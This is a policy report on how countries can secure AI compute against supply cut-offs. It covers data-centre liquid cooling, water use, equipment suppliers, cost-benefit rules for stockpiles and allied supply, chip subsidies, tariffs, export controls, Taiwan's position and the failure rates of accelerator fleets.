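The heat first enters a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the chip and has coolant channels about 0.2 millimetres wide. A Rubin chip gives off up to 2.3 kilowatts. If the coolant leaves at 55°C and the chip can't exceed 110°C, everything between the two can add at most

(110 − 55) / 2,300 ≈ 0.024 degrees per watt

Electronics360 cites a consensus that cold plates of this kind can cool chips of up to about 2 kilowatts. Rubin chips exceed that and are already in full production, so the estimate was too low.

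The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The CDU passes the heat to building water in a separate loop, which keeps dirt in that water out of the narrow coolant channels. Carrier, an American cooling company, sells CDUs of 1.3 to 5 megawatts, according to ACHR News' *HVAC manufacturers respond to growing data center backlash*. The example site would need about 170 of the 5-megawatt units, plus spares.

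Outside, the building water can give up its heat in three ways.

| Equipment | How it works | Temperature limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow outdoor air over finned pipes | Water stays several degrees warmer than the air | Little power, no water |
| Evaporative tower | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | Can cool water below the air temperature, especially in dry air | Water |
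| Chiller | A compressor pumps heat from cold water to warmer air or tower water, using a refrigerant that boils and condenses | Works in almost any climate | Much more power |

### Climate, coolant temperature and PUE

Whether a site needs chillers depends on the difference between the coolant temperature and the outdoor air temperature. Suppose the building water has to be 2°C cooler than the coolant, and a dry cooler can bring that water to within 6°C of the air temperature. Coolant at 45°C then needs no chiller until the air reaches 45 − 2 − 6 = 37°C. An older system that needs building water at 17°C would need chillers whenever the air was above 11°C.

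In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "no water chillers are necessary" for data centres with the new chips. Shares in the chiller makers Johnson Controls and Trane then fell by 7.5 and 5.3 percent, according to Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026). In *Nvidia says AI's water challenge is largely solved* (2026), a Microsoft engineering executive told Axios that the warm coolant used with these chips could remove the need for chillers in most climates most of the time, even in Arizona.

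Huang's statement is too strong for the hottest places. On a 50°C afternoon in the United Arab Emirates, the air is almost as hot as the water coming back from the racks, so chillers or evaporation would have to provide nearly all the cooling. Nvidia's head of cooling says chillers may be needed for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates. A site in such a climate could shut down for those 88 hours if it lost its chillers, and would lose only 1 percent of its yearly compute.

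*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) simulated a medium-sized data center in Tampa, Florida. Over six summer days, dry-cooler fans drew 9 to 17 kilowatts to reject up to about 2 megawatts of heat. A chiller and cooling tower drew 260 to 386 kilowatts. Over a year, replacing air cooling with 45°C water cooling lowered power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.43 to 1.25 and total energy use by 38 percent.

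More than half of that saving came from removing the servers' own fans. PUE counts fan power as computing power, so PUE alone would not show most of the benefit. But the result implies that fans used 29 percent of the air-cooled servers' power, which seems high, so a real site would probably save less.

PUEs vary widely in practice. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists averages of 1.08 to 1.16 for five of the largest American operators in 2024, and 1.23 to 1.46 for seven companies that rent out data-centre space. The global average is 1.41, according to International Energy Agency figures in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026).

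A planner sizing a grid connection needs the PUE on the hottest afternoon, which is higher than the yearly average. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, a gigawatt supports 455,000 accelerators at a PUE of 1.1 but only 400,000 if chillers raise it to 1.25.

### Water use in theory and in practice

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. A tower that rejected a full gigawatt this way would evaporate

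1,000 / 2.4 ≈ 417 kilograms a second, or 36,000 cubic metres a day

which is 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. It would also have to drain some water before minerals built up. Han and colleagues find that data centres evaporate about three-quarters of what they take in, so the site would need a supply of about 48,000 cubic metres a day.

The table applies reported and modelled rates to a gigawatt of computing. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives the figures for Amazon and Google, and Microsoft publishes its own.

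| Case | Litres per kilowatt-hour | Cubic metres a day for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 average | 0.12 | 2,900 |
| Microsoft, 2025 average | 0.27 | 6,500 |
| Cooling towers, Nvidia's estimate | 1.1 | 27,000 |
| Google, 2025 average | 1.15 | 27,600 |
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.5 | 36,000 |
| Evaporative cooling in the UAE, modelled by Syed and colleagues | 3.0 | 72,000 |

A desert AI site may need more water than Amazon's low figure suggests, because that figure is an average that includes ordinary servers and mild climates, and Amazon says it cools with air 90 percent of the time. The UAE estimate is the top of a range of 1.8 to 3.0, so it is probably too high for an efficient new site.

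Syed and colleagues also estimate that immersion cooling, which submerges servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut water use in the UAE by 98 percent. Immersion only moves heat out of the servers, so the saving depends on releasing that heat outdoors without evaporating water, which takes more power in hot weather.

Measurements from two Nevada data centres owned by the same company show this trade-off. According to Han and colleagues, the one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has an average PUE 6 to 10 percent higher than the other. The gap widens in summer, when operators say water cooling can cut electricity use by 25 to 35 percent.

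Desalination makes the choice easier for a rich coastal state. A modern reverse-osmosis plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so producing 48,000 cubic metres a day takes

48,000 × 3.5 / 24 ≈ 7,000 kilowatts

or 7 megawatts. At the Tampa model's ratio, chillers would draw up to 190 megawatts to reject the same gigawatt of heat. Syed and colleagues warn of a loop in which more computing needs more desalination and therefore more energy, but by this estimate the extra energy is small. The larger risk is that the computing would depend on a coastal plant that an enemy could attack.

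### Peak demand and water permits

A site that evaporates water only on hot days uses little water over the year, but its pipes still have to carry peak demand. Han and colleagues find that peak daily use is often six times the daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Annual totals are therefore a poor guide to whether a town can supply a data centre.

In an Indiana district, a new water project will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion. A large data centre there has been promised 8 million gallons (30,000 cubic metres) a day, but may not be able to run at full capacity until the water arrives in 2031. A new customer would wait as long for a large GE Vernova turbine. Finding and developing an entirely new water source can take 20 years. Cruzes notes that a water permit can limit a decision that began with demand for compute.

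Dry coolers avoid the wait for a water connection, but they need a larger power supply for hot days. A government should choose the cooling method before it applies for a water or power connection.

### Who makes the equipment

| Item | Leading makers | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | AVC, Auras, Cooler Master (Taiwan), Boyd (United States) | Each design must fit its chip and pass the chip designer's tests |
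| Heat spreader (the accelerator's lid) | Jentech (Taiwan) for Rubin | Single source |
| Quick connectors | Danfoss (Denmark), Fositek (Taiwan) | Must not leak when technicians unplug them under pressure |
| CDUs | Delta (Taiwan), Vertiv, Boyd, Carrier, Trane (United States) | Several interchangeable makers |
| Pumps | Grundfos (Denmark), Wilo (Germany), Xylem (United States) | Ordinary industrial product |
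| Chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls (United States), Daikin (Japan) | Several makers |
| Compressors | Danfoss, Bitzer (Germany), Copeland (United States) | A chiller usually needs the same model again |
| Refrigerants | Chemours, Honeywell's former refrigerant business (United States), many Chinese makers | Easy to store; China mines more than half of the raw fluorspar |
| Coolant | Many chemical companies | Easy to store |

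Lead times for cooling equipment are moderate. Linesight puts chillers, indoor air-cooling units and cooling towers at 20 to 43 weeks worldwide, with signs of improvement. That is less than half the wait for large generators. Linesight's American price index for the main cooling equipment rose only 10 to 12 percent between early 2024 and late 2026. Cooling companies have also expanded quickly. Carrier tripled its manufacturing capacity for data centres in three years, according to a trade report by ASHRAE, the American society of cooling engineers.

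Zhou, by contrast, calls cooling a bottleneck and describes cold plates, coolant distribution units (CDUs) and connectors as irreplaceable. All three are essential, and cold plates alone make up 32 to 40 percent of a liquid-cooling system's cost, but newcomers have been able to enter the market. I-Connect007 reported in 2025 that Fositek was expected to rival Danfoss's share of connectors for one of Amazon's liquid-cooling systems.

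The chip lid made by Jentech is the clearest single-source item, according to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026). The lid goes on during packaging, so a country that imports finished accelerators gets it with them. Losing Jentech would stop production of new Rubin chips but would not affect installed ones. Nvidia has centralised purchasing of cold plates and named four suppliers (Lee, *Nvidia standardizes Vera Rubin liquid cooling, names four cold plate suppliers*). A country with good machine shops could probably make usable plates, but it would need the chip's dimensions and might lose the maker's warranty.

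Cooling therefore looks like an ordinary industrial need that many countries could meet, partly at home and partly from several competing foreign suppliers. Countries that already make car radiators, refrigerators or industrial pumps have many of the necessary skills. Importers can also order early, because some equipment isn't tied to one chip. *Trane launches LiquidStack CDU 2.X for AI data centres* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Trane designed its newest coolant distribution unit (CDU) for operators who have to choose their cooling before their accelerators.

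Special cooling fluids carry more supply risk. 3M, a major maker of immersion cooling fluids, decided in 2022 to stop making them by the end of 2025, and its customers had to find substitutes. Supply could also be a problem for cold plates in which the coolant boils, which Electronics360 expects in large deployments from 2027. A state that wants to avoid single-source fluids should use water and glycol for as long as they can cool its chips.

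### When cooling fails

The time before equipment overheats is roughly

seconds = heat capacity × temperature margin / heat per second

If the pumps stop, coolant stops flowing through the cold plates. Suppose a 2.3-kilowatt chip, its plate and the coolant inside together absorb 0.8 kilojoules per degree, and the chip is 25 degrees below its temperature limit. The chip would reach that limit in 0.8 × 25 / 2.3 ≈ 9 seconds. Chips automatically slow down or switch off to prevent damage, so a pump failure usually interrupts work without ruining the hardware.

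A failure of the outdoor cooling equipment leaves more time, because the pumps keep moving heat into all the water in the pipes. With 10 cubic metres of water per megawatt, and if the water can warm by 10 degrees, the site has about seven minutes. The pumps therefore need battery power, but the chillers can stay off until the generators start. Carrier's newest large chiller returns to full cooling within three minutes of a power cut, according to BriefGlance's *Carrier's New Chiller Addresses Data Center Cooling Reliability Concerns*.

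Leaks are more frequent but usually local. If a large site has 300,000 connectors and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, about 30 will leak annually. Temperature sensors are poor at detecting leaks early because metal and air warm slowly. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) found that coolant pressure and humidity change much sooner. Its proof-of-concept system detected 97 percent of leaks, though a working data centre would be a harder test.

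A drought order can shut down evaporative cooling on the hottest days, when the site needs it most. A three-day reserve for a one-gigawatt site would be about 144,000 cubic metres of water, or nearly 60 Olympic pools. It may be cheaper to install enough dry coolers for essential work and pause the rest.

Spare parts are easier to store than water. Danfoss relies on distributors that keep a minimum stock of hoses and couplings for rush orders, as Stevens (2026) describes in *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*. A country preparing for a cut-off needs such a stock within its borders, along with pumps, seals, filters and coolant. It also needs staff who know which coolant is in each loop. A chemist cited in Borecraft's *From funeral services to GB200 cold plates* saw a mixture of two supposedly compatible coolants ruin a cooling system within 48 hours.

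## Choosing what to build, share, stockpile or do without

Pumps and coolant are cheap enough to store, while a rival to ASML is far too expensive for almost any country to build. Most inputs fall in between. To guard against losing one, a government can make it at home, bring in a foreign company's plant, buy from an ally, stockpile it, redesign the product to avoid it, or keep control of something the supplier's country needs as leverage. It can also accept the risk.

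### A rule for each input

To compare these options, add what each costs in a normal year to the loss it would leave uncovered:

total yearly cost = yearly cost of the option + yearly chance of a cut-off × remaining loss

The option with the lowest total is the best. The invented etching gas from the audit is an example. If firm D stops supplying the raw compound, the country's fabs lose the equivalent of 4.8 months of output. Suppose a month of output is worth $1 billion and the chance of a cut-off is 5 percent a year. The figures below are invented too.

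| Option | Yearly cost | Remaining loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 0 | $4.8 billion | $240 million |
| Domestic plant | $150 million | 0 | $150 million |
| Foreign company's plant on home soil | $60 million | $2.4 billion | $180 million |
| Approved supplier in an allied country | $20 million | $1.2 billion | $80 million |
| Larger stockpile | $7 million | $0.48 billion | $31 million |
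| Process redesigned for another gas | $80 million | $0.5 billion | $105 million |
| Something the supplier's country needs | $30 million | $4.8 billion, at half the chance | $150 million |

The foreign plant leaves half the loss because its owner's government might order it to stop as well. The ally might keep its gas for its own fabs, and we assume a one-in-four chance of that here. The stockpile needs 480 more tonnes to last the nine months it takes to approve a new source. At $100,000 a tonne and 15 percent a year for capital and storage, that costs about $7 million a year. The stockpile still leaves some loss because there is a one-in-five chance that approval takes a full year.

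Nobody can estimate the chance of a cut-off very accurately, so it helps to work out how wrong the 5 percent could be. The stockpile is better than doing nothing if the chance is above

7.2 / (4,800 − 480) ≈ 0.17 percent a year

or about once in 600 years. The domestic plant beats the stockpile only if the chance is above 30 percent. A planner doesn't need a precise forecast to choose between them.

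A second measure is worth much less than the first. Once the country has the stockpile, adding the allied supplier would cost $20 million a year but reduce expected loss by only $18 million.

The rule can mislead if planners apply it to each input separately, because one event may cut off several. If an embargo stops both gas and photoresist, and the fabs have nine months of gas but only three of photoresist, production stops after three months. The planner should therefore list everything that one opponent or one war could cut off, find the cheapest protection for each item, and compare the combined cost with the loss that event would cause. It also makes sense to hold stocks that last equally long, since production stops when the first essential item runs out.

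For a middle-sized country, the evidence on each stage suggests roughly these choices.

| Input | Likely best choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers, glass cloth, optical modules | Stockpile | Cheap, and they keep well |
| Photoresist, insulating film | Second approved supplier | They spoil within months |
| Server assembly, most cooling equipment | Domestic production | Ordinary industrial skills are enough |
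| Large transformers | Standard designs and spares | Long lead times, but few failures |
| Leading-edge logic dies | Allied supply | National demand would fill only a tiny part of a fab |
| EUV machines | Do without | Useful only to a country with a leading-edge fab |
| Accelerators | Allied supply, plus spares | Installed ones keep working for years |

Governments can easily overestimate how much control they gain from a foreign-owned plant on their soil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's "sovereign AI" deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. Host states later nationalised the oil. A state that seized a TSMC fab would probably gain much less, because the fab would lose its process updates, foreign engineers and spare parts.

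### What full self-sufficiency would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of regional self-sufficiency in chips comes from a 2021 study by BCG and SIA, the American chipmakers' association. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, by Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, considers a hypothetical in which each region has its own complete supply chain, large enough to make all the chips it already used. Compared with the existing global chain, this would have required at least $1 trillion in additional upfront investment and raised chip prices by 35 to 65 percent.

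No single government would pay that global total, because it covers every region. For the United States alone, Varas and colleagues estimated that making all the chips the country uses would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives. The two figures are not comparable, because the global one is upfront investment to meet existing demand across the whole supply chain, while the American one is a ten-year cost for manufacturing.

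Two of the five authors worked for SIA. The association's two-page summary, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, uses the estimate to help argue for $50 billion in federal incentives. SIA's members sell worldwide and stood to receive some of that money, so they had an interest in making self-sufficiency look very expensive and a subsidy look like good value. The estimate may still be about right, since duplicating factories and research is costly.

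It is also five years old. Chip demand has grown enormously since then, and the same amount of capacity costs nearly twice as much for TSMC's newest processes as it did for 5 nm, so the same exercise would probably give a higher figure today. But $1 trillion no longer seems impossible, and time and know-how now look like harder limits than money. Five American technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026 alone, according to CNAS, and governments are on track to spend more than $1 trillion on sovereign AI by 2030, according to the World Economic Forum essay.

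Higher chip prices would make compute considerably more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $44 billion, of which about $30 billion is computing hardware. If hardware prices rose by 35 to 65 percent, the data center would cost 24 to 44 percent more. This is an upper limit, because hardware prices include large profit margins and many parts that are not chips.

More recently, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated the cost of moving one stage of the supply chain. In its model of a fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nm, a wafer costs about $4,000 in Germany. A subsidy of roughly half the investment would lower that to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan. The $1,000 difference comes to $400 million a year for one fab. Moving one stage is a much easier goal than self-sufficiency, because the German fab would still buy the same machines and materials from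 the same global suppliers.

The institute attributes about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States to labour, mostly because American wages are higher. A one-off construction grant would not remove that gap, and the institute considers transparent subsidies per wafer among the most effective measures. TechInsights found that labour is a much smaller share of the cost at the leading edge.

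### American grants and tariffs

The United States passed the CHIPS Act in 2022. By January 2026 the government had committed $33 billion in grants and $7 billion in loans to 52 projects, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures cited in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026). The commentary also cites estimates that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion, and a war $10 trillion.

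The decision rule gives a rough test of whether the grants are worthwhile. Suppose that the United States would bear a quarter of the loss and that the chance of a blockade is 1 percent a year. The expected American loss is then

0.01 × 0.25 × $2.7 trillion ≈ $6.8 billion a year

Spread over ten years, the grants cost $3.3 billion a year, so they would have to prevent about half of the loss to pay for themselves. If the danger is instead a 1 percent chance of war, preventing 13 percent of the loss would be enough. Pollard and Brown estimate the first Arizona fab's share of the world's advanced wafer output in 2026 at only 2.3 percent, so that fab alone would not prevent enough of the loss in either case. SIA thinks American investment could eventually bring the country's share to at least 28 percent. At that level the grants would probably be worth their cost, provided the country could also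 package the chips.

Tariffs are the other main tool. Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of AI chips and related products. The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, notes that the country fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. But it exempts imports for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer imports in the first half of the year largely escaped the duty as a result.

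The data-centre exemption may not last. The Commerce Department had until 1 July to report on it to the president but had published nothing by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

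Stan cites a technology industry association's estimate that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. At the import volumes of early 2026, a 25 percent duty would raise about $72 billion a year. If the association counts that duty as a cost, its figure overstates the national loss, because the government would collect the money.

A tariff on finished servers is an expensive way to pay for American fabs. A 25 percent duty on $30 billion of hardware for a one-gigawatt site is $7.5 billion. By the highest estimate, 3 nm wafers from Arizona would cost 2.4 times the Taiwanese price, adding about $1.5 billion to the cost of the site. A per-wafer subsidy could cover that premium for a fifth of what the tariff would cost data-centre owners.

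The US government is also protecting domestic producers of some raw materials. In August 2026 it imposed a 15 percent tariff and minimum import prices on polysilicon, the purified silicon in wafers and solar panels (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces tariffs, minimum prices on polysilicon imports* (2026)). The extra cost to chipmakers should be small, since blank wafers make up less than 0.1 percent of a site's cost. A minimum price could therefore keep domestic suppliers in business quite cheaply, although solar developers would pay more.

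### The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan

Under a deal signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and promised favourable treatment under any future chip tariff. These terms come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

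Under the chip quotas, a Taiwanese company building an American fab for 20,000 wafers a month may import 2.5 times that amount, or 50,000, free of the chip duty during construction. After the fab opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity, or 30,000. The total the company can supply to the American market duty-free stays at 50,000, but 20,000 of it now comes from the American fab. Even a company that builds the fab as agreed could therefore continue to supply 60 percent of that total from Taiwan.

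It is unclear how much investment the deal has caused. When TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, the American government credited the agreement. In the same announcement, published by NIST, TSMC's C. C. Wei attributed the increase to strong demand from American customers. Both could be true, since a company that was going to expand anyway would still want the tariff relief. Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20–30 billion in September, according to *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (Taipei Times, 2026).

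Taiwan has had trouble securing firm terms in exchange. In June its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted to settle the duty-free quotas before any broad chip tariff and said the later that tariff came, the better (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). In July Cheng said a new 10 percent rate on certain Taiwanese products was not final because it depended on a separate American investigation (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). The Thai news site RYT9 reported that by 26 November the United States had proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, though Taiwan's government was confident its rate would stay at 15 percent. A factory takes years to build and decades to pay off, so Taiwan's commitment is much harder to reverse than the United States'.

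### China, Japan, Europe and Britain

China has come closest to trying to build everything. Its plans for technological self-reliance go back to 2006, and according to the World Economic Forum essay it has spent $150 billion, partly on replacing Dutch lithography. It also guarantees demand for domestic toolmakers, because chipmakers must now buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from them. This rule moves some of the cost from the state to the fabs, which lose yield on weaker tools. But it lets the toolmakers learn from problems on working production lines, which they could not do while fabs bought foreign machines.

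The McKinsey Global Institute reports that older, 28 nm-class chips sell for 25 to 30 percent less in mainland China than identical ones made elsewhere, because so many companies expanded at once with Chinese subsidies. The country is still short of leading-edge logic and high-bandwidth memory. Subsidies seem to have worked best where the technology was already available to buy.

Japan's strongest position is in materials and tools that others need, such as photoresist, insulating film and mask inspection equipment. State-backed takeovers of JSR and Shinko keep some of these suppliers under Japanese ownership. But export restrictions can weaken this position. Korean companies began to qualify their own suppliers soon after Japan imposed restrictions on South Korea in 2019. Rapidus, Japan's attempt to make leading-edge chips, is a separate and much riskier project.

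The EU's Chips Act, in force since 2023, aims to mobilise about $50 billion. Much of that is for older processes, which suits Europe's car and machinery makers but does little for AI compute. The EU's auditors found in 2025 that the bloc was on course for less than 12 percent of the world chip market by 2030, against a target of 20 percent. A proposed successor, Chips Act 2.0, would improve the mapping of supply chains.

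Before publishing its AI Hardware Plan in June 2026, the British government had offered to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups as a first customer. That would pay for only about 3 megawatts of data centre, but an early order can help a small company raise money and test its product. Britain has no leading-edge fab, so it would still depend on a foreign foundry to make an advanced British design.

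### Pax Silica and promises between allies

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to make supply among friendly countries more dependable and reduce their reliance on China. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The first seven included Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML. The Netherlands and Germany joined in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

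The Pax Silica declaration is a framework for coordination, which is much weaker than a guarantee of supply. The European Commission announced that it had signed in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), dated 25 June. Thirteen days earlier, the American order on Anthropic's models had cut off users in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a producing state can withdraw access "without regard to alliances".

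They recommend that smaller states negotiate access guarantees but also prepare for them to fail. Each state would run models on its own hardware, keep open-weight models ready and share larger facilities with its neighbours. In terms of the decision rule, it would rely on allies for new accelerators and use domestic capacity to limit the loss if an ally stopped selling.

### Specialisation and supply as pressure

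The best argument for keeping a global supply chain is the fixed cost of research. Varas and colleagues put research and development at 22 percent of the chip industry's sales. If four regions each had their own industry, with a quarter of the global sales but the same research programme, research would take 88 percent of each industry's sales. In practice each region would do far less research, and chips would improve more slowly. The World Economic Forum essay adds that specialists improve together, since better lithography allows new chip designs, which need faster memory.

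The research argument is a good reason to have few companies at each stage, but not to put their factories in one place. TSMC, for example, can develop a process once and use it in both Taiwan and Arizona. The argument therefore counts heavily against founding a rival in every country, but only slightly against paying an existing leader to build abroad.

A second argument is that countries which depend on each other have more to lose from fighting. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that this holds only while they expect trade to continue. A state that expects a cut-off may go to war before its position gets worse, as Japan did in 1941 after the American oil embargo. If Copeland is right, threats to withhold chips or minerals weaken trade's restraint on war.

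Governments have often threatened to restrict exports. Japan has done so with chemicals, the United States with chips and chipmaking tools, and China with minerals. China's mineral controls of October 2025 unsettled prices even though China suspended them, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*.

Mutual dependence seems to have limited one of these disputes. In 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software about a month after imposing it, in a deal that also covered Chinese rare earths. Each side urgently needed something the other supplied. Most middle powers have no comparable leverage, and the Dutch case suggests that even a monopoly may not be enough, because ASML depends on American and German parts. For these countries, leverage is a useful addition to stocks and second suppliers but a poor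 substitute for them.

### Whether export controls sped up Chinese substitution

The share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic suppliers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. The timing suggests that American export controls, which began in October 2022, helped. But China had pursued self-reliance for 16 years by then, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The controls probably mattered most by pushing fabs to buy domestic tools, which they had avoided while they could buy better foreign ones.

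The effect of export controls on substitution has varied with the difficulty of the technology. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies already had usable products and needed customers. In EUV lithography, they had little to build on, and no Chinese EUV machine is known to have made a working chip. Controls therefore seem to speed up substitution most in the technologies where China could catch up soonest.

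The controls can still be justified even though they speed up substitution, because they also reduce the compute China has now, while it still makes far fewer AI chips than the United States. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive should accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a large lead today, while someone who expects a long and fairly even competition has more reason to keep China buying foreign tools.

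Supporters of selling finished accelerators to China say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. CNAS argues that during a shortage, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied companies. When uncertainty over the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which had confirmed American buyers. This is good evidence that sales to China reduce the supply for American companies, at least while TSMC's fabs are full.

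American policy had become less strict by then. In January the government eased its licensing criteria for some AI chip exports, one day before announcing the 25 percent duty (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The National Law Review explains that companies importing H200s into the United States and re-exporting them to China would pay the duty and could not reclaim it. Such sales raise money for the United States but give China compute that its own fabs would struggle to supply, and the duty may not deter a buyer with few alternatives.

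### Whether moving fabs weakens Taiwan's protection

The "silicon shield" is the idea that TSMC's importance protects Taiwan. China might hold back from an attack because it would lose Taiwanese chips, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs them.

Export controls already keep China from freely buying the most advanced AI chips that TSMC makes, so China has less to lose if TSMC's fabs stop. It would still lose older chips and much of its foreign trade.

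American fabs could weaken the second, but not by much this decade. Once TSMC completes all its announced plants, about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity will be in Arizona. Even if this reduced the estimated $10 trillion cost of a war by 30 percent, the world would still lose $7 trillion. The actual reduction would surely be smaller, since American fabs would not reduce the losses to shipping or most other trade. An American president who would defend Taiwan to avoid a loss of $10 trillion would probably do so to avoid one of $7 trillion.

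President Lai Ching-te argues that the industry's expansion has strengthened Taiwan's international ties and made the supply chain more resilient (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain*, 2026). His government signed the January deal under the threat of tariffs, so he has a reason to present it favourably. But refusing to build abroad would also have carried risks. Customers that feared losing their Taiwanese supply would have had more reason to support Intel or Samsung, and the United States might have become less willing to defend Taiwan if tariffs had raised the price it paid for Taiwanese chips.

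Taiwan can keep much of its leverage as long as TSMC develops each new process there first. The Arizona fabs would then need Taiwanese engineers and research to keep up, and the United States would still have a strong interest in Taiwan even after all the planned fabs opened.

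## Testing whether compute would survive a cut-off

After a government chooses its stocks, allies and domestic plants, it still has to find out whether they would work in a cut-off. A useful test specifies which supplier is lost, for how long, and which service must continue. For example, officials can check whether public hospitals could run their diagnostic models at today's volume if no accelerators arrived for three years, whereas "Could we cope without Taiwan?" is too vague to test.

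The test should track installed compute, new production and operations separately, because they fail at different speeds. Operations means the staff, software, power and permissions needed to run a service on working chips.

### How an installed fleet shrinks

If a country starts with K₀ accelerators and a fraction f fails for good each year, then after t years it has

K(t) = K₀(1 − f)^t

With 5 percent yearly failures, 86 percent remain after three years. Suppose a rival started with the same number and tripled its stock each year. The rival would then have 27 times as many as it began with, and the country's size relative to it would have fallen from equal to

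0.857 / 27 ≈ 3 percent

The country could still run nearly everything it ran on the first day of the cut-off, but could no longer compete at the frontier. Whether that counts as surviving depends on the goal the government had set.

Tripling in a year is close to the recent growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the latest year at 2.6 times, and an older Epoch AI estimate puts growth in computing power from Nvidia chips at 2.3 times a year since 2019.

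Failure rates are harder to find, because operators publish interruptions instead of permanent losses. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Faults in the accelerators or their memory caused 31.6 percent of these. With eight accelerators to a server, that is

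0.0023 × 365 / 8 × 0.316 ≈ 3.3 percent a year

The table compares this with two other machines for which Epoch AI gives figures. The last two columns show the country's size relative to a rival that started at the same size.

| Basis | Yearly failures | Left after three years | If the rival grows 2.3 times a year | If it triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 accelerators | 3.3% | 90% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
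| Illustration | 5% | 86% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 training run | 10.5% | 72% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Titan, a supercomputer of the 2010s | 29% | 36% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

These rates are too pessimistic because they count every failure as permanent, when a restart or a repair fixes many of them. But the repair may depend on the supplier. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring the vendor to fix them. If half of the failures required the vendor and the vendor left, the fleet would lose 11 to 26 percent a year. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced accelerators, likewise found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time. A country can therefore lower f by training its own repair staff.

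The failure rate may also rise as chips age, rather than stay constant. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A new fleet would then keep 91 percent of its chips after three years, 50 percent after five and 9 percent after seven, while the formula with f = 5 percent leaves 70 percent after seven. Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate, because large AI data centres are too new. Goedecke found no evidence that Summit, a supercomputer with more than 27,000 Nvidia chips, had to replace them all between 2018 and 2024. He also relays an online comment about a university cluster that lost under 20 percent of its chips in six years, or less than 4 percent a year. It seems reasonable to plan on losing 5 percent a year for the first three years and to count on very little compute after the fifth.

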